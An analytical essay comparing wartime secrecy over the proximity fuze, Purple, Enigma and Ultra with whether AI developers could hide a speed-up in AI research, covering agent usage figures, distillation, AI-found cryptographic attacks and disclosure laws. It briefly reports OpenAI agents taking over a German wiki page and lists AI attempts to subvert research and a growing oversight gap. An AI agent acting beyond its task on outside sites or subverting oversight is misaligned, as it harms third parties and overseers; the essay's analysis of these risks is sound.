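Britain made a similar gift in the late summer of 1940, when the scientist Sir Henry Tizard led a technical mission to Washington. It gave the Americans Britain's proximity fuze research and the cavity magnetron, a small device that generated powerful radio waves short enough for compact radar sets. Britain hoped for American secrets and equipment in return but did not make the gift conditional on them.

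The United States was still neutral, so its forces might never have used the proximity fuze or short-wave radar against Germany. But Britain was short of factories and could obtain equipment made in American ones. Those factories later produced the fuzes that defended London against flying bombs, and short-wave radar helped defeat the U-boats. Bargaining before sharing the secrets would have delayed both the fuzes and the radar.

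### Purple for a glimpse of Enigma

Both countries were more cautious about codebreaking. On 5 September 1940 General George Strong, an American officer visiting London, cabled Washington to ask whether it would exchange everything it knew about German, Italian and Japanese codes. *A History of U.S. Communications Intelligence during World War II* (Benson, 1997) reports that the US naval attaché complained that Strong had already made the British an offer, which astonished them.

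The US Army supported the exchange because it could not intercept German or Italian military traffic itself. On 4 October, a week after the first complete Purple decrypts, its head of intelligence proposed giving the British the solution. The US Navy objected. The British had not yet offered anything of similar value, and the army believed the navy also feared helping them break American ciphers. According to the NSA, President Roosevelt's military aide reported on 24 October that the president had approved.

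Two army and two navy officers sailed for Britain early in 1941 aboard the new battleship HMS *King George V*. They took one Purple machine according to Benson's history, but two according to his article *The Origin of U.S.-British Communications Intelligence Cooperation (1940-41)*. At Bletchley Park their hosts passed them off as Canadians to all but a few of the staff.

Abraham Sinkov, who led the army pair, recalled in an *Oral History Interview* (1979) that the British told them about Enigma only shortly before they left, and only after they had promised secrecy. The British explained in general terms how a crib and fast machinery could reveal the rotor settings, but the Americans took home no rotor wirings or machine. Benson adds that they could not take notes and that the army officers could tell only three named people. Sinkov misremembered the visit as lasting two weeks, where Benson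 puts it at ten weeks, but both say the briefing gave too little detail for the Americans to repeat the British success.

Sinkov thought the British had given more than the Americans if Enigma was counted, but less if it wasn't. His judgment about Enigma depends on whether learning that a cipher can be broken is worth as much as being able to break it. The Americans had handed over a working machine that the British could use at once. The British soon sent a Purple machine to their codebreakers in Singapore.

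The British still had good reasons to withhold a fuller explanation of their work on Enigma. They stood to lose far more if Germany changed Enigma than the Americans did if Japan replaced Purple, and the United States was not yet at war. The US Army also had no German military traffic on which to use it.

The visit also led to exchanges in which both sides contributed. In February 1941 British and American naval codebreakers met in Singapore, where the British supplied valuable information about JN-25. The two groups then traded intercepts and results by radio in a private cipher, and sent material in bulk on the weekly Pan American flying boat.

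### Dividing the naval work

The British wanted the Americans to concentrate on Japan and leave German ciphers to Bletchley Park. This arrangement became harder to defend after the U-boats adopted the Shark cipher in February 1942, because ships were sinking off the American coast and the British had no decrypts to offer. According to a timeline by the Codes and Ciphers Heritage Trust, the head of the US Navy's codebreaking organisation became convinced that Britain was hiding a success against Shark. He was wrong, but Britain's earlier reticence about Enigma had given him reason to be suspicious.

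In September 1942 the U.S. Navy proposed to build its own bombes for the four-rotor machine. Commander Edward Travis, who ran Bletchley Park's military work, went to Washington and reached an agreement at the start of October. Under the *U. S. Navy Department Agreement with the Admiralty* (1942), the British would stop trying to break Japanese naval codes at Kilindini in East Africa, and the unit there would read messages only by using solutions found elsewhere. The Americans took control of the joint unit at Melbourne. In return they would send the British their solutions and any warning of Japanese moves in the Indian Ocean. Both countries would work on U-boat ciphers.

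Britain thereby gained the help of American engineers and factories in attacking Shark. The first two American bombes began tests in Ohio in May 1943. But the Royal Navy's Eastern Fleet now depended on Washington for much of its intelligence about Japan, and the head of Bletchley Park's naval section was unhappy about it. An agreement of October 1944 went further by requiring Bletchley Park to give "full priority" to any Japanese naval task the Americans assigned, though it remained free to make suggestions or complaints.

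The Americans had also gained the means to act on U-boat decrypts without British consent, as the Admiralty found when it objected to attacks on refuelling U-boats.

### The quarrel over Enigma

The US Army had no such agreement, and a minor dispute revealed its resentment. In December 1942 the army refused to let Alan Turing, who was in the United States on a scientific mission, see a speech scrambler at Bell Laboratories. Field Marshal Sir John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, appealed to General Marshall, who replied that Britain kept similar secrets from the US Army. Dill was "horrified" and assured him that "we hide nothing".

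Dill's explanation a month later was less sweeping. He said the British were willing to show the Americans everything in England, but reserved the right to bar them from working on the most secret traffic while in the United States. The US Army let Turing see the scrambler, but its officers still wanted to read Enigma themselves. They expected to have their own machines running by April 1943, but their stations were too far away to intercept enough German traffic.

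In March the British chiefs of staff refused to send the traffic, arguing that work outside Britain would endanger the source. Marshall had weakened the American case in January by writing to Dill that giving the Americans more of this material would increase the risk. The general negotiating for the army in London had never seen the letter. By mid-March the War Department was considering whether to end all exchange of intercepts with Britain, and the British representative in Washington hinted that Britain might do the same.

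The British had some reason to worry about security. That month the US Army recognised that an enemy had compromised the code its military attachés used, which cast doubt on other American ciphers. Britain's record was no better, since the Germans were then reading the convoy cipher that the British had introduced. Either country could have exposed Ultra by sending it in a weak cipher.

Britain's refusal to share did not stop the Americans from solving an Enigma machine themselves. In January 1943 codebreakers from the US Coast Guard, working under the navy, solved one that German agents used for messages between Cologne and South America. The Americans had broken the cipher independently, so they had made no promises to the British about how to use it. The head of MI6 heard that the Coast Guard was giving the results to the FBI. He cabled his representative in Washington that any leak, or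 any action based on the messages, could endanger all the work on Enigma. The representative replied that the FBI had not received the results.

### The BRUSA agreement

On 17 May 1943, Travis and Strong, by then the army's head of intelligence, signed an agreement usually called BRUSA, for Britain and the United States. The War Department (1943) approved it in June. The agreement covered the ciphers of the Axis armies, air forces and secret services. Naval ciphers stayed under the 1942 agreement, and the two countries exchanged diplomatic traffic under separate arrangements.

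| Enemy traffic | Main responsibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| German and Italian armies and air forces | Britain | BRUSA, 1943 |
| Japanese army and air force | US Army | BRUSA, 1943 |
| Japanese navy | US Navy | Naval agreement, 1942 |
| U-boats | Shared | Naval agreement, 1942 |

Britain concentrated on Enigma because it was close enough to hear German stations and had years of practice with the machine, while the Americans had more people to spare for Japanese army codes, which they had failed to break before the war. Duplicating the work on Enigma would also have required many more people to know the secret.

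Britain and the United States agreed to tell each other everything about how they intercepted signals and solved ciphers. Liaison officers could see all the decrypts and choose what to send home. Americans would go to Britain to learn to solve Enigma on British machines, while researchers in Washington worked on new methods. Anyone who joined the work in Britain could transfer elsewhere only for very urgent reasons, which kept people who knew the secret away from the front.

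The two countries also had to use their most secure ciphers to send decrypts or technical information. If either learned that an enemy was reading one of the other's ciphers, it had to report this immediately, then act carefully enough to protect the source of the discovery. This clause was valuable because codebreakers are often the first to notice that their own side's cipher has been broken, as the Allies had just done with the convoy cipher.

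The Americans accepted the British security rules for Ultra in exchange for access to it. Special Liaison Units (SLUs) applied these rules in the field. Neither country could change the rules without the other's consent. The head of the British codebreaking organisation kept the final decision on what went to commanders in the field.

An example shows why Britain insisted on this. Suppose Britain alone has a 95% chance of keeping a secret each year, and it shares the secret with an ally whose chance is 80%. If leaks in the two countries are independent, the chance that the secret lasts three years falls from 86% to 44%. If the ally adopts the same rules and raises its chance to 95%, the three-year chance is 74%.

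Sharing still has a disadvantage in that example, so the ally has to contribute enough to justify it. But by 1943 Britain could no longer have the 86%. The Americans were building machines and had already solved one kind of Enigma, so Britain's realistic choice was between a partner who followed its rules and one who did not.

The agreement took time to work. According to Benson, the War Department received its first German army or air force Enigma decrypt on 27 August 1943. British officials, and perhaps Strong himself, then had second thoughts about how much the American liaison officers should do, and the two sides had to settle the details again in September. Britain also held back a "reserved" series of decrypts, including Vatican and French secret service messages, until a later deal. By the end of the war, 15 American officers were selecting Ultra at Bletchley Park and in London, and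 another 43 were handling it in the field.

According to The Black Vault's *ukusa agreement 1940 1956*, the two countries reaffirmed their partnership after the war in a March 1946 agreement, now known as UKUSA.

### French and Chinese allies

From early 1941, Britain and the United States had an understanding that neither would pass decrypts to a third country, even an ally, without the other's consent.

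France had once been a full partner. Its intelligence service had bought the documents that helped Rejewski, and until June 1940 Britain shared decrypts from the main German air force key with the French. After France fell, Gustave Bertrand promised that his staff would keep the secret, and they apparently did. But when a new French army fought under American command in 1944, none of its officers could see Ultra.

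The French First Army reasonably distrusted American estimates for months, because the sources its officers could see often conflicted with them. *American Signal Intelligence in Northwest Africa and Western Europe* (Howe, 2010) describes how agents' reports in early 1945 persuaded even the American staff of Sixth Army Group that large German forces were in or near the Colmar pocket, a German bridgehead west of the Rhine. Ultra contradicted these reports, and the army group committed only one American corps to help the French clear the pocket. Officers who had only the agents' reports would have expected a harder fight.

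Excluding the French from Ultra also spoiled an attempt at a joint headquarters. The American commander of the First Tactical Air Force wanted French and American officers to serve together on its staff, so no Ultra could be brought into the building. The three Americans cleared to see it attended a briefing at Sixth Army Group each morning instead. Their Ultra officer complained that there were just enough Frenchmen to keep Ultra out, but too few to bring the benefits of a combined staff. Most of the French officers were "non-working deputies".

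It was hard to keep Ultra completely secret from allies in the same office. The Ultra officer at the army group suspected that a French major in the intelligence section, who was too polite to ask, had guessed what was behind the locked door.

The Chinese received even less. They asked for decrypts under an agreement on cooperation with the US Navy, and the navy's representative in China went to Washington to support the request. Officials there refused. Instead, the navy set up a unit in Chongqing with about 100 Americans and as many Chinese, which had to start from nothing, without technical help from other codebreakers. The unit solved some simple codes used by Japanese river traffic, but these had little intelligence value. The Chinese got training and a share in the work, but no access to secrets worth protecting.

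### Warnings to Stalin

Britain and the United States had decrypts to offer the Soviet Union before it became an ally. Until Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, the Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Hitler and was supplying him with raw materials. If the British had told Moscow how they knew about the coming attack, someone there might have told Berlin.

In April 1941 Churchill sent Stalin a warning based on an Enigma decrypt about German armoured divisions moving towards southern Poland, but attributed the information to a trusted agent. The USCIB review also describes an agreement between Britain and the United States to pass on a warning derived from Purple messages, but its compiler was relying on memory and cited no document.

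The disguise made these warnings as easy to dismiss as the "Boniface" reports. Stalin also suspected that Britain wanted to draw him into the war, in which case it would send such a warning whether or not an attack was coming. If he had seen a 20% chance of an invasion that summer and thought the warning 1.2 times as likely with an invasion coming as without one, it would have raised his estimate to just 23%. Evidence he thought ten times as likely with an invasion coming would have raised it to 71%.

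But the British could not easily have supplied such evidence, because someone who suspected them of inventing an agent could also suspect them of inventing a decrypt. To prove a decrypt genuine, they would have had to let Soviet codebreakers intercept the German messages and read them with the right settings, which would have revealed the whole secret.

Stalin also rejected warnings from his own spies, who had no reason to serve British interests. A more convincing source might have helped, but Stalin's belief that Hitler would not attack yet was probably a greater obstacle than the disguised source.

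After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the British had much more intelligence to send. Bletchley Park broke a German army key used on the Eastern Front on 27 June, and the next day Churchill ordered that Stalin receive the intelligence, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). It went by radio to a British officer in Moscow. Soviet commanders could compare these reports with what the Germans did over the following days. The French later learned to trust American estimates in the same way. Stalin could not test the source like this when he had only a single warning of an invasion and had to decide whether to believe it.

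## Could a speed-up in AI research be used in secret?

Ultra was useful only when someone acted on it, usually where the enemy could see the result. A developer whose AI models speed up its own AI research can use them in private. Its staff can have a model write code, run experiments and help design the next model on the company's own computers, and rivals may see nothing until a better product appears. This kind of speed-up therefore looks easier to hide than a codebreaking success.

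A developer could try to keep three things secret: that it has a stronger model, how much the model speeds up research, and how its staff built the model and organised their work around it. The model's existence is the easiest to give away, because one sentence can reveal it. In late March 2026, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished files belonging to the AI company Anthropic on an unsecured system. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the files included a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. They were exposed because the system made files public by default, not because anyone had stolen them.

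The size of a speed-up is much harder to discover, even for the developer.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, gives figures on how the company's own researchers used coding agents, AI programs that write and run code with little supervision. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for each of the heaviest users.

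The company also reported that its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the human staff's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure means 24.8 hours of agent running time per human workday, with many agents running at once. This does not mean that research is moving three times as fast, because a researcher can quadruple the agents' hours by setting four of them to work on the same problem and keeping only the best answer.

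OpenAI was fairly open about these limits. It expected the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than the measures it published, because the tasks that agents do badly would take up more of people's time. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but the company's computing capacity had also grown. People had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research but did not say by how much.

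### How much faster research goes

The effect on the whole depends on the work that AI can't do. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If agents do half the work ten times as fast, the work as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. However fast the agents are at their half, they can't more than double the overall speed.

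| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |

The last few per cent of tasks to be automated matter most. A developer could seem only moderately faster for a long time and then pull away as its agents took over those tasks, or it could stay at that pace because they never did.

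Experts disagree about which is more likely. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Some participants expected AI to take over one research task after another, with each gain speeding up the next. Others expected progress to level off because some tasks would resist automation or each further improvement would take more work to find. A third possibility was that research would go very fast but keep creating new kinds of work for people. The participants found that new evidence might not settle the argument in advance, because each side could explain away awkward results. For example, one side sees a weakness in today's models as a lasting bottleneck, while the other expects better software to remove it soon.

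A 2026 review by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, found good evidence that AI was doing more of the research. In one open-ended project on AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23%. But IFP found only limited evidence that AI's general abilities were improving faster as a result. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, but as of August, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

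Both results could be right, since a developer can test models that outsiders have not seen. But Anthropic also had an interest in the result. For now, the evidence that AI does much of the work is considerably stronger than the evidence that progress has become much faster. The size of the speed-up matters for secrecy because a small one is hardly worth hiding. A developer that does research 20% faster than an otherwise equal rival gains a lead of about ten weeks in a year. At three times the rival's speed, it would gain two years.

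### The argument for lasting concealment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers might keep their best models to themselves. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on sale. The leading developer could use it to extend its lead, and might release less to protect that lead. Toner and colleagues describe a possible outcome in which an enormous acceleration takes place "in secret inside AI companies", with few visible effects until the resulting systems suddenly have a very large impact.

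Concealment can last only while the developer can gain from the model without showing it to anyone. In the short run, it can do this by using the model for research, as developers already do before releasing new models. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, this use has high stealth because, unlike sinking a ship, it causes rivals no loss that they might investigate. But a better research process only produces better models, and sooner or later the developer will want to sell them or use them against a rival. The developer also gives up income while it waits, because computers that run experiments cannot serve customers.

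Outsiders must also be willing to credit the developer's progress to something else, such as more computing power or better staff. This is the strongest part of the argument. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, points out that estimating how much progress is due to AI also requires estimating the contributions of human research and computing. Suppose a developer is improving twice as fast as the year before, and an outsider thinks extra computing and staff explain a factor of between 1.2 and 1.8. AI then accounts for a speed-up of between 11% and 67%. METR adds that such measurements come late, because abilities can't be measured until they appear in a model.

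Even watching a developer's computers might not help much. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the computing it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the difference, so someone who could measure only the total would have noticed almost nothing. This kind of cover is as good as the Ninth Air Force's because, in both cases, the other explanation is largely true.

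Rivals are already responding to a speed-up they cannot see, which weakens the assumption that secrecy would prevent a response. As with the proximity fuze, the idea is public and only the working details are secret. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026, and it now aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push every leading developer to automate as fast as it can. A rival already trying as hard as possible would do little differently if it learned the exact size of the speed-up.

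A developer has more to gain by hiding a speed-up from governments than from its competitors, because a government that knew how fast the developer was moving might tighten security, impose rules or start a programme of its own.

### Why discovery would do less damage

Cancellation, one of the three ways to lose an advantage, hardly applies here. When the U-boats adopted a new cipher, Bletchley Park's existing methods stopped working overnight. If a rival learned tomorrow that OpenAI's research was going twice as fast, OpenAI's agents would work just as well the day after. In the model of when to use a secret, the expected loss from using it is (*P* − *S*)*V*. Both parts are small here, because internal use adds little to the risk of discovery and discovery destroys little of the value. The hard decision about Ultra was whether to hold it back, but the owner of a research speed-up has almost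 no reason to do so.

Companies that need customers and capital also have a reason to publicise their progress. Within weeks of publishing the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays, OpenAI repeated it in a business essay, *The work now within reach*, as an example of what its products could do for others. The same incentive makes such announcements less reliable, because a company can choose flattering measures or exaggerate. Churchill did not have to persuade investors that Bletchley Park was productive, and a state AI programme with a secret budget would also have less need to advertise, although it might still want to impress a rival.

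Outsiders could watch for several signs. Most of those in the table come from the list that Toner and colleagues compiled.

| Sign | What it might mean | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on research shifts from staff to computing | The developer trusts agents with more of the work | Training each model costs more |
| The developer hires fewer junior research engineers | Agents have taken over their tasks | It is saving money |
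| A long gap separates internal use of a model from its release | The developer wants to keep its best model for research | Safety testing, or too few computers to serve customers |
| Models improve faster than computing and staff would predict | Research itself has sped up | Someone had an unusually good idea |
| An unreleased model produces a striking result | The developer has an ability that it does not sell | It spent exceptional effort on one problem |

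No single sign would be strong evidence of a secret speed-up. Developers treat much of the relevant information as proprietary, and hiring would probably change late, since agents could take over people's work before the company stopped recruiting. Several signs together would be harder to dismiss, just as four ambushed U-boat meetings were stronger evidence than one.

Published results are the most revealing sign, because they show what a developer's model can do. In July 2026 Anthropic published attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Claude Mythos Preview had found both before its general release. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, one researcher developed the HAWK attack with the model over a week, and another built software that let the model find the AES attack by itself. Neither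 attack threatened any system in use, but readers learned that Anthropic had a model that could do original work in cryptography, though not how the company had made it.

Nobody has publicly documented a case of a developer or state concealing a large research speed-up. Toner and colleagues treat it as a possibility, and Stix and colleagues stress how little outsiders know about internal deployment. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists, because a successful concealment would leave nothing to find. Historians wrote about the war for almost thirty years without knowing about Ultra. Companies are known to have kept quiet about other things. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed an incident in which a group of its agents took over a German wiki page, until evidence of it emerged in early September. The incident came to light because the agents had acted on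 someone else's website. Agents that only ran experiments inside the company would not have left such a trace.

### Distillation and the recovered fuze

A rival can copy some of what a model does without knowing how its developer built it. In distillation, the rival sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies issued an advisory accusing companies based in China of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", according to NSA's *News & Highlights*.

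A rival could try to copy a model by distilling it, much as German engineers could have tried to copy the proximity fuze from an unexploded one. The dud would have shown them how to make the fuze, while someone who distils a model sees only its answers, which is closer to watching where the shells burst. Unlike shell bursts, though, those answers can be used to train another model to give similar ones.

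The copier does not get the original developer's training methods, experimental results or system for managing agents. It may still get part of the research speed-up. If the copied model writes good code and runs experiments well, it can help the copier's staff as it helps the developer's.

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work, is more like Julius Rosenberg's theft of a complete fuze. IFP recommends that the US government develop security guidelines to prevent the theft of weights. A thief could run the model immediately, but would need many computers to run thousands of copies. Similarly, German industry would have needed factories as well as a fuze.

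Keeping a model internal protects it from distillation, much as the ban on firing proximity fuzes over land kept them out of German hands. The drawback is also similar, because customers go without the model, as the artillery went without the fuze. The Allies lifted their ban when they judged that a copy would come too late to matter, and a developer could reason the same way. If rivals need six months to distil a model and the developer expects to have a much better one in four, it loses little by releasing the current one. Faster research therefore makes it safer to release each model, which is a reason to expect that a developer with a real speed-up would keep selling products. The exception is a model so much better at research that a rival could catch up by using its copy.

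### The lattice results

The closest parallel to Ultra is codebreaking by AI models. In November 2026 Anthropic had results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers, which could, if large enough, break much of today's encryption. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, records that Anthropic first approached several of the group's members on 16 November. The company published the results on 30 November.

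Its main result was a faster quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind used in two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack is "quasi-polynomial", which describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, *n*. In a simplified example, if an attack needs 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If it needs *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, the work rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, so making the problem bigger adds much less protection.

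The standards are safe from the attack as it stands. They keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding more components, and the computation the attack needs rises steeply with the number of components. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions. Anthropic found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. But CIRG expected others to improve the quantum attack soon, and advised users to choose the highest security level they could.

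Anthropic had difficulty keeping the results confidential even for the two weeks in which outsiders checked them, and rumours spread before publication. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work backwards from it to the text, but anyone who guesses the text can check the guess. Another user, Michael DeBono, had AI models produce plausible titles until one matched, much as Bletchley Park had tested its cribs.

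Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, had also heard about the work and would not lie about it when readers of his blog asked. He wondered why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumours began, since it posed no immediate danger. Two weeks is very short compared with how long Ultra stayed secret, but the people involved were not under wartime secrecy laws and expected the paper to come out anyway. The leak is better evidence of how fast news of a finding can travel among experts than of how long a determined organisation could keep one secret.

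### The findings that officials did not publish

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic's paper, the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed other "recent discoveries" affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA, without describing the discoveries, told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

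The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice work, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He would not name the affected algorithms, and he expected that only states would be able to exploit the weakness.

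Outsiders immediately tried to work out the secret from the advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) looked at which systems the NSA wanted removed and which it would still accept for a while. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Because officials had announced no breakthrough in building quantum computers, he also thought the attack must work on ordinary computers.

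His reasoning is plausible but not conclusive. None of the methods that the NSA wanted removed is approved for its most sensitive systems, so the list may only repeat existing rules. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance contains no statement that anyone had broken the methods. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, whom officials had briefed, caused further confusion. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his advice to assume that the problem affected anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common method. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, notes that the Cloudflare head soon backed off and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

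The officials could hardly have avoided revealing something, because the owners of millions of computers will not replace their encryption unless someone tells them which kind to replace. The Admiralty, by contrast, could send a convoy south without telling its captains why.

### Repair or exploitation

Whoever discovers a weakness in a shared cipher can exploit it by reading other people's messages, or repair it by telling everyone to change systems. The British didn't face this choice with Enigma, because they didn't use it themselves. A weakness in a shared cipher also leaves the discoverer's own country vulnerable, just as British radar was vulnerable to Window.

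Whether a government should exploit a weakness or repair it depends mainly on how soon someone else will find it. Suppose the government would gain 10 by exploiting the weakness for a year and lose 50 if an enemy found it in that time. Repair is the better choice if the chance of that is above one in five. AI makes rediscovery more likely, because a rival may soon have a model as good as the one that found the weakness. Axelrod and Iliev advised owners of secrets that are less likely to last to use them sooner. When the owner has the same weakness, a shorter expected life is also a reason to give up the secret and make the repair.

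Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suggests that something like this has already happened. In 2015 the NSA left a common 256-bit curve off its list of approved methods. Wang suspects that the agency already knew of a weakness, exploited it for years, and called for repair only after AI models had rediscovered it. This is speculation. The NSA protects top-secret files and might have dropped the curve just for a wider margin of safety, and Whitehouse described the discovery as new.

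In public, the officials chose repair, but repair is slow. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch to new ciphers by the end of 2030, and an American order of June 2026 gives agencies until 2035 to finish. Meanwhile, an intelligence service that knows the details could read the messages of anyone who has not yet switched. It could also read messages it has already stored, which no new cipher can protect. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted traffic to read later.

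Revealing a research speed-up would not let the other side fix anything, because the speed-up is not a flaw. But it may help a developer find many flaws that it could either report for repair or keep secret. A developer that reported each flaw promptly could still keep quiet about how quickly it was finding them.

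## Who should be told about AI research speed-ups

A developer whose research has sped up can tell nobody outside, a few officials or evaluators, its rivals, or the public. The risk depends on what it shares. A figure for how much research has sped up gives a rival nothing to copy. Access to the model would let the rival speed up its own research, and a full account of the methods could help anyone with enough computers build a similar model.

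### Telling nobody

Few people openly argue for telling nobody, but developers tell nobody by default for a while. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, guessed in April 2025 that a new ability typically existed inside a company for three to nine months before the public heard of it. His essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to hide the AGI for longer, while using it to speed up their research, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown.

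Kokotajlo's main objection is that too few people would check the work. A few dozen staff would judge whether the system was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. They might lose control of the system if they were wrong, and even if they were right, they would hold unprecedented power. He expects the leaders to tell the president, who would then see a later whistleblower as a traitor. In that case, briefing the president would protect the project from scrutiny.

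He compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Ultra is a counterexample, since Germany never established that the Allies were reading Enigma. But AI companies have not kept secrets nearly as well as Bletchley Park did, as the exposure of Anthropic's draft announcement and the rumours about its lattice results showed.

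A developer that keeps a speed-up secret must also decide how to treat leaks. Suing an employee for revealing that research has tripled in speed would suggest that the figure is correct, just as the failed attempt to prosecute the *Chicago Tribune* suggested that its Midway story had exposed a real secret. The developer has less to fear from this than the US Navy did, because a rival that learns of a speed-up cannot undo it. The developer may therefore be more willing to punish leakers, which makes legal protection for them more important. California protects some employees who report dangers, but late amendments to its AI law removed protection for contractors, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

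### What the law requires now

That law, SB 53, took its final form in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

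The summaries cover the risk of catastrophes, such as an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A developer that had tripled its research speed could honestly report that it saw no such risk and never mention the speed-up. It also would not have to publish a report on the model responsible for the speed-up until it made that model available to outsiders.

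California's legislators may not learn much either. The law expressly lets officials pass safety incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. Stanford Law School's (2025) outline of an August 2025 draft lists a clause on "internal use assessment publication", so the drafters had apparently considered making the assessments public. The late amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than the market price of what each of OpenAI's heaviest agent users consumes in a year.

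New York's RAISE Act also provides for confidential quarterly summaries, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant to research speed, because developers that follow it must describe how they have used a model, including any use in developing other models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither California's law nor the European code specifies which facts about internal use to report or make public. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

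US securities law protects investors, not the general public. Listed companies must disclose certain information that matters to investors and must not mislead them, but they have no general duty to reveal every important fact as soon as they know it. A company might eventually have to disclose a speed-up in its filings if it changed the company's prospects. If the company used the speed-up only for research, it could probably leave it out for some time, as long as it said nothing misleading about it.

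The state laws may not last in their present form. In June, Roll Call reported on a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November elections but thinks a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

### Officials and evaluators

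Companies could tell officials much more in confidential reports than they do now. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how much AI research is automated and what effect this has. Some track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. The gap widens, for example, if agents produce more code than the staff can review. The paper also rates how sensitive each measure would be for a company to share.

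| Measure | What it could show | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | AI could do more of the work | Low |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps | Researchers are more productive | Low |
| Computing needed to reach a given score | Methods are improving faster | Low to moderate |
| Number and seniority of researchers | AI is replacing staff, or fewer people are left to check it | Moderate to high |
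| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | The research needs more checking | Moderate to high |
| AI's part in major decisions | People are handing over control | High |

The two least sensitive measures are weak evidence of a speed-up. AI systems can do well on test tasks without making real research much faster, and staff can misjudge how much AI helps them. Anthropic, for example, estimates that its staff had an average fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, but this does not mean that its research goes four times as fast. Companies are also likely to publish good results and leave out bad ones. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments collect some of the more sensitive measures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

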